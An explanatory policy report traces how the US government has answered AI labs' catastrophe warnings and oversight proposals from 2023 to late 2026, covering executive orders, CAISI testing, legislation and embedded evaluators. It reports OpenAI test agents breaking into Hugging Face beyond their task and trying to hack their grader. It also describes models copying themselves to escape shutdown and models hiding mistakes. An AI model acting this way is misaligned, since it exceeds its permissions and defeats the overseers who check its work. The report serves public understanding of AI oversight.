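# How the United States government has answered AI catastrophe warnings and the industry's own oversight proposals

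## The warnings, the proposals and the people who answer them

Since 2023 the heads of the largest American artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe. In 2026 the warnings grew more urgent, and some of the same executives proposed that evaluators from outside organisations work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee, to check whether safety practice matches the companies' promises. A company can adopt this check for itself but cannot impose it on its rivals, so the executives have turned to the federal government to do that. Federal officials disagree about whether AI poses much danger.

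A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The American labs that matter most in this report are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through its DeepMind laboratory), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

### What the labs fear

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems among the technology's serious risks. He also lists economic disruption, a different kind of harm that plays little part in the debate over catastrophe.

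Amodei gives the example of a cyberattack by a swarm of AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step. The swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and control them together as a botnet. He worries that agents could do this within 6 to 12 months of his writing and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though both figures are his own guesses.

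The fear about biological weapons is that a model will give a malicious person expertise that used to take years of training. Anthropic said in September that unidentified people had tried to get past its controls to build such weapons, and that one attempt was traced to a military research complex, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s going to be fine’*.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer stop it. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says that because a model is only code, it could copy itself to thousands of other computers, and unplugging the first machine would then achieve nothing. The labs connect this fear to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building more capable AI systems, perhaps faster than people can check the results.

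Nobody knows how likely any of this is. One insider, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (getting a model's aims to match human ones), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger and Coxon both say that current models pose no threat of extinction, and Coxon told CNN that the worst these models can do is hack into something and perhaps do a lot of damage to infrastructure, according to *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* in International Business Times Australia.

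The word "catastrophe" covers a very wide range of harms. Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Both a bad enough botnet and human extinction would meet that threshold, and some of the disagreement in Washington comes from people arguing about one while their opponents mean the other.

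### The events of 2026

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large library of AI models and tools. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. They hurt no one and did little economic damage, but the case is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the victim was a real company. Amodei also concedes that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

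On 28 July, the week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The labs use "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing that. Fortune (2026) described these as tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", and the signers left open when they should be used. The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300.

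The letter had support from company leaders as well as staff. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

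Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in protest on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 150 million views. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his equity vested, so he had no shares there to talk up. His complaint was about what the race would push companies to do next. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

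Amodei published his essay four days later, on 12 September. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, then coordination among labs in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, and he immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators. Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without endorsing a particular measure, and later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 30 November Amodei went further and called for a federal law, outlining its principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

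### Who answers in Washington, and with what powers

President Donald Trump can do a good deal without Congress. He can direct federal agencies by executive order, but an order binds private companies only where an existing statute gives him that power. His order of early summer 2026 shows this limit. It created a 30-day safety review for new frontier models, which labs may decline, as Sanger and Volz explain in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. He can also persuade companies to sign promises, as six did on 29 September in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's official name for AI since that day.) And he can veto a bill, which then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

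The people around Trump matter because so much of the government's response is discretionary. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, all influenced the decision to restrict two Anthropic models in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) describes as a body to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. The Force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and to recommend a federal role, according to *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), which cites Reuters. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at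 the beginning of February 2027. Any power the Force has over a lab comes from the agencies its members run.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) can only give advice. Sacks co-chairs it, and its members include Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle, as Fox Business reported in *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. Trump has asked the council for a report on AI's risks, so some of the people who will describe those risks to him lead companies that profit from AI.

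Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, advises the President on national cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies responsible for it. He cannot license a model or order a lab to withdraw one. But a senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that his office and Bessent have shown the most concern about runaway AI in an administration that mostly wants to speed up AI development. Cairncross now also helps run the government's main AI testing body.

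That body is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, for abilities that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make biological or chemical weapons. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see the model's underlying abilities. By its own count, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

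The centre has expertise but hardly any authority. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic give it early access to their models by voluntary agreement, and it has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Nobody in the government or at the labs has a legal duty to act on what it finds. It gets $10 million a year, lacks a permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Commerce Department itself has a much stronger power, export controls, which it used against Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Transformer's reporting suggests that the centre's tests had little influence on that decision.

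The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, enforces consumer protection and competition law. It can investigate a lab and take it to court for deceiving customers, for example by advertising a safety test it never ran. No statute lets the FTC approve or refuse a frontier model before release.

Congress would have to supply most of what is missing. Only a statute can require every frontier lab to admit auditors, license those auditors, set state laws aside, or give the testing centre a legal basis that the next Commerce Secretary cannot remove. A general power to block dangerous models would also need a statute, since export controls serve a different purpose. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill provides for licensed assessors,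 emergency restrictions and a targeted override of state law, as amuse sets out in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

Members of Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without passing a bill. Passing one is harder because no single committee is the natural one to lead on AI, and the Cato Institute thinks any bill will have to survive the veto of a President who wants light regulation. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must start over.

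### Four terms in the dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, through its design or influence on those who enforce it. A mandatory yearly audit would be an example if the big labs had lobbied for it knowing that a new competitor could not afford the fee.

Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have preempted, for three years, state laws specifically about the development of AI models. States would have kept their authority over what happens once a model is in use (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

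A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which a rule applies to a model's developer. A law might, for example, cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators also use financial thresholds. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the preceding 36 months.

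An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. If a government ordered the developer to withdraw such a model, copies already downloaded would still work. The 30-day federal review excludes these models, an omission Sanger and Volz count among its loopholes.

### Five answers

Officials and legislators have answered the labs in five ways. Trump dismisses the warnings and says he worries about losing to China. Sacks suspects the motive behind them, and described Coxon's posts as a coordinated media operation to frighten the public into accepting regulation. Vice President JD Vance would rather trust the companies' promises. At the unveiling of the accord, he praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive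 order and industry accord*. Obernolte and Trahan want to legislate. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). These groups overlap somewhat, since the Los Angeles Times also lists Sanders, along with the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, among the people the FRONTIER Act has brought together.

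## How federal policy moved between 2023 and August 2026

The federal position has changed direction twice since 2023. The Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from the labs, then required them to report on their largest training runs. Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on the day he returned to office, and his officials spent much of 2025 trying to keep states from writing their own rules. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. About two months later, Trump signed an order inviting the labs to show such models to the government first.

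### The Senate hearings of 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specifics, Altman made three proposals, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He would create an agency that could license the most capable AI efforts and revoke those licenses. He would set safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by independent experts.

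Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models such a law would cover. Altman replied that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computation used in training, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. He did not want the law to slow down start-ups, open-source developers or individual researchers.

Senators of both parties liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and urged the committee to empower an agency that can grant and revoke licences. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with the technology and had to have an agency. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them",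 and doubted that Congress had the speed or expertise to do it. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only witness who resisted. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, and Graham could not understand how she saw no need for a new one.

Senators and witnesses also raised the risk of regulatory capture. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the people they are meant to watch, and he proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent industry critic, warned of rules that would change nothing of substance but be so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat chairing the hearing, worried about rules that help "the big guys to get bigger". He also said the companies' scientists would easily outmaneuver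 an agency that had no scientists of its own. Even Altman listed the burden on small companies among the dangers.

In a half-joking exchange, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job but would happily send recommendations, and nobody objected to a lab suggesting its own regulators. So the suspicion that Sacks and others voice in 2026 dates back to the licensing proposal, and at this hearing people who wanted action on AI raised it.

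The hearing is weaker evidence that senators feared a catastrophe. Blumenthal told Altman that his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs, and Altman answered him about jobs. Altman said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus pointed out that he had never named his worst fear. Senators spent far more of the three hours on elections, copyright, privacy and children than on catastrophe. Near the end, Hawley read out a list of harms that included lost jobs and degraded elections but not mass death.

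Hawley asked the witnesses about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman thought the letter framed the issue wrongly and preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length, although he expected that a time to pause would come. Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not wait, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody was pausing. Altman's view of slowing down has changed since then.

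The same subcommittee heard from Anthropic on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, set up testing and auditing for new and more powerful models, and fund research to make those tests reliable. Reuters reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) that his warning about biological weapons alarmed both Democrats and Republicans. Congress passed no licensing or testing law afterwards, and the White House acted on its own.

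### Promises, then a duty to report

Four days before Amodei testified, Biden had announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He brokered a second round in September (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft, publish their models' abilities and limits, and develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

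Biden's officials wanted something in place quickly, and the companies agreed to keep the promises until regulation on the same matters took effect. Nobody was assigned to check compliance, and the document contained no penalties. The companies kept their promises unevenly. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reports that Blumenthal commended the administration for recognising the need to act but thought the promises were too vague and impossible to enforce.

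On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which had some compulsion in it. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and deals with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy as well as with dangerous models. Biden's officials defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples:

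- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model with safeguards against these uses still counted, because users might get past the safeguards.

Biden then told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing such a model. The company had to describe its training plans and security, say who held the model's parameters, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Commerce was to write a technical definition of the models covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower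 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

This duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War to give presidents power over industry for national defence. The act allows the government to demand information. Critics objected that a law about wartime production was a poor fit for commercial software.

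The order required developers to disclose the results of any red-team tests they ran, but they could report alarming results and release the model the next day. The law firm Linklaters describes the order as having imposed testing and reporting requirements, which slightly overstates the testing part. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the reports every quarter, but Biden left office before it became final.

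The administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the same week as the order, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute's staff test new models before and after release. Government testing remained voluntary under Biden, although reporting was compulsory.

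### The reversal of 2025

In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy, told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

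This followed from an election rather than any discovery about the models' safety. The new officials thought that losing to China was the greater danger, and they soon had an example to cite. On inauguration day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best.

Vance explained the new view to other governments at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also made the capture argument, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials ought to ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

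The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation because it was part of the Commerce Department and did not depend on Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that censorship and regulation had for too long been imposed under the guise of national security. CAISI was to be the industry's main contact in government, protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules, and examine foreign models for back doors. Its testing changed less than its name. Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements and told the staff to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

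By then the administration's allies in Congress had turned to the states, which were passing AI laws while Congress passed none. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation to Trump's budget bill, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted states to remain free to protect musicians and children. After a compromise between her and Ted Cruz of Texas collapsed, she proposed removing the freeze, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

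The 99–1 margin exaggerates the opposition to the freeze, because senators could vote to remove it without liking the state laws. Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The result does show that the Senate would not set state laws aside without federal rules to replace them.

The advisers' plan appeared on 23 July. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three orders with it, none of which dealt with catastrophic risk. They aimed to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government, speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI.

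America's AI Action Plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommended research into why models behave as they do, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot depend on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. That passage treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, whereas Biden's officials had treated a model's escape from human control as a danger in itself. The plan also proposed that agencies steer AI funding away from states with AI rules it called burdensome.

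Trump took up that idea on 11 December 2025 in an order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He had no statute to override state AI laws, so he opposed them indirectly. He directed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation preempting state AI laws, with exceptions that included child safety.

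The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over the state's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law concerns bias in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a victory may not settle much about state rules on catastrophic risk.

Officials also worked on bills before they became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, had written one, HB 286, that covered any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's cancelled order. Developers earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

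On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, which Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) attributes partly to the letter. Most of the bill's requirements were about disclosure, and the letter left no room for amendments, which suggests that the White House objected to any state regulation of frontier labs. The White House's opposition does not seem to have hurt the bill's sponsor, Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, though many things besides AI affect primaries.

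### Mythos and the fight over the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding unknown software vulnerabilities that only trusted partners could have it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had similar abilities. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the two models changed the administration's mind about dealing with frontier AI. Trump's officials also already regarded this danger as their job, since a model that can break into banks is a problem for the Treasury even if no one there believes in runaway AI.

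Bessent summoned the heads of large Wall Street firms to ask how exposed they were, and Cairncross kept in close touch with worried security experts. Both wanted stronger protections. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators, opposed the protections, as did Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. This account comes from anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, who may have had a stake in the dispute.

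The same people say that Vance was among the officials who suggested using the Defense Production Act to make labs disclose information and work with the security agencies. Biden had based his reporting requirement on the same law, and Trump had cancelled that requirement about fifteen months earlier. If they are right, this was a shift for Vance, who had said in Paris that he was not there to discuss safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a contract dispute over safeguards on military use of its models.

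Early drafts of a new order would have compelled labs to share models before release, according to The Straits Times' sources. Trump planned to sign a version on 21 May but called it off, fearing that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Sacks had phoned Trump to stop the order. Other technology leaders called too (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

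The effect of the calls is unclear. Trump signed an order on 2 June. Mitchell describes the May version as broader, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers also found them similar. If Lennett is right, the compulsory part was already gone before Sacks called, and the main effect of his call was a twelve-day delay, not a change of policy.

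### What a lab submits, and what happens if it declines

Executive Order 14409 takes up three pages. Much of it concerns defending federal computers and finding and patching software vulnerabilities with industry's help. The review of new models is in section 3, where Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design it. The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the steps:

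1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios and others, and the decision rests on classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to keep it secure and confidential.
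3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

So a lab submits the model itself and does not have to file the kind of training plans or test results that Biden's officials demanded.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe it as a wait before public release. Public release usually comes later, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. Sanger and Volz count open-weight models as outside the review. The order does not explicitly exempt them, but a scheme that gives a few partners early access makes little sense for a developer who plans to release the model to everyone at once.

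A company may decline without penalty under the order. Trump added a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. But the clause applies only to that section, and officials have powers under other laws. Labs have a much harder time planning for how officials will use those powers than for a written penalty. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic after a dispute over the safety of Mythos and of Fable, the consumer model derived from it. Bessent had first pressed the company to take the models down voluntarily. Lutnick lifted the controls in early July, but by then, according to The Straits Times' sources, both Anthropic and OpenAI were acting as if the June order were mandatory.

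The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). In mid-September an administration official told The Straits Times that Trump's advisers were still developing it with the industry. Bessent had also helped plan an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. That proposal had not moved beyond the drafting stage.

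The July attack on Hugging Face showed another limit of the review. Some of the OpenAI models involved were unreleased, and the government's 30 days of access come just before a planned release. OpenAI could therefore have participated fully in the review and still had the same agents loose in July.

### The Biden and Trump instruments compared

| Instrument | Voluntary or binding | Who tests | Which risks it names |
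|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | Voluntary | The companies, with outside experts | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; models that copy themselves; bias and other social harms |
| Biden's order of October 2023 | Binding duty to report | The companies, which send their results to the Commerce Department; the AI Safety Institute by agreement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control; many social harms |
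| Trump's order of June 2026 | Voluntary | The government, with classified tests and the NSA's director deciding which models qualify | Cyberattacks |

Biden and Trump differ less on compelling AI labs than their speeches suggest. Biden could require a lab to disclose information, but his order did not let him make it wait. Trump formally asks for less, but his officials followed up with export controls, a cruder tool than anything in Biden's order. Neither adopted the revocable licence that Altman had proposed to the Senate.

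The list of risks shrank the most. Biological weapons were the example that alarmed both parties in 2023, but the June review does not cover them, so testing for them depends on CAISI's separate agreements with the labs. Loss of control is also no longer on the list. A defender of the order could argue that Trump was responding to a cyber danger his officials already faced, and that a narrow review the labs use would be more useful than a broad one they resent.

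CAISI was already evaluating frontier models before release when Trump issued the June order, so Ropes & Gray (2026) are not quite accurate in calling it the administration's first direct engagement with that work. The order gave the leading role to the security agencies, which consult NIST's director among other officials. The NSA knows far more about breaking into computers than NIST does, and keeping the tests secret stops developers from training a model to pass them. But outsiders cannot see the threshold, so they cannot judge whether it is sensible or whether the agency applies it equally to labs the President likes and labs he does not.

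## The labs' proposal of outside evaluators inside their companies

The 30-day federal review comes late in a model's development. The evaluators Amodei proposed in September would be inside the labs all the time and could watch the companies train and test their models.

### The three steps

Amodei's first step is outside evaluators, who would check a lab's promises, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. Their work would cover the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

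In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

The third step is an understanding with authoritarian governments, mainly China. Amodei would keep export controls on advanced chips in the meantime. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one.

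Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, but the second depends heavily on the first. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to limit how fast they improve their models, each would be tempted to cheat, and neither could see what the other was training. Evaluators inside both companies could tell each whether the other was complying. Until the labs make such an agreement, the evaluators can only hold a company to its own promises, and it could keep all of them while still improving its models very fast.

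Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He writes that studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

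He thinks current models have these problems in a form researchers can study, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. Labs could spend it on alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He believes this would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But nobody has done this research yet, and the problems might remain after the extra time has passed.

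### What he asks of government

In September, Amodei asked governments to require the other frontier labs to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Because laws take time, he thought the labs should start setting voluntary standards at once.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. According to Outlook India, he also argued that government should have the authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks.

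The law he outlined in November has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. The speed limits are the most ambitious. Enforcing one would require measuring how much of a lab's research its AI systems are doing and how much that speeds the lab up, and most of the evidence is inside the lab.

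Amodei said in November that Anthropic had also taken first steps towards following these five principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time.

### The case for evaluators on the inside

Supporters of the plan argue that outsiders can see little of what the labs do. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says that most AI research happens within the frontier labs, which makes it hard for policymakers to tell how fast the technology is advancing (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

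A tester given access to a finished model for a month can learn a lot about what it can do, but may never find out that an earlier version cheated during training or that half the safety team argued unsuccessfully for delaying the release.

Outside evaluators can read material that the labs cannot publish and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious people, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The company says it aims to narrow the gap between what it understands about its systems and what its evaluators understand.

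The argument for making every lab do this is about competition. Suppose engineers at one lab discover that their new model hides its mistakes and want three months to fix it. If the other labs carry on, the careful lab loses customers, and the public is hardly any safer because it may get a rival's model with the same fault. If every lab has to find and fix such faults before release, a lab that does the work properly no longer falls behind for doing it.

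Amodei claims that under coordinated pacing the labs would lose no commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead. The second claim is harder to defend, because it holds only if Chinese developers also slow down or are behind by more than the length of the delay.

Amodei also thinks a company can influence its rivals by example before any law exists. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

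Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI fits this theory fairly well. But a promise is easy to make, so what the companies then set up is more useful evidence.

### What the evaluators at Anthropic may see

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what frontier models can do and how they behave. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report drawing on Reuters. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working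 on alignment risks.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models, meaning the design of the networks. METR's people may also work for other companies, and Anthropic fears its designs could leak. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six are bound by agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

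The exclusion of architecture probably matters little for much of the evaluators' work. They can check whether the company ran the safety tests it promised without knowing how a network is built. The exclusion could matter a good deal if a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, because the evaluators would then depend on Anthropic's willingness to tell them.

### What they may publish

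The labs and the evaluators had more trouble agreeing on publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a lab discovers a training method that makes its models much better at hacking, it may want to keep the method from competitors, but anyone assessing the risk should know about it.

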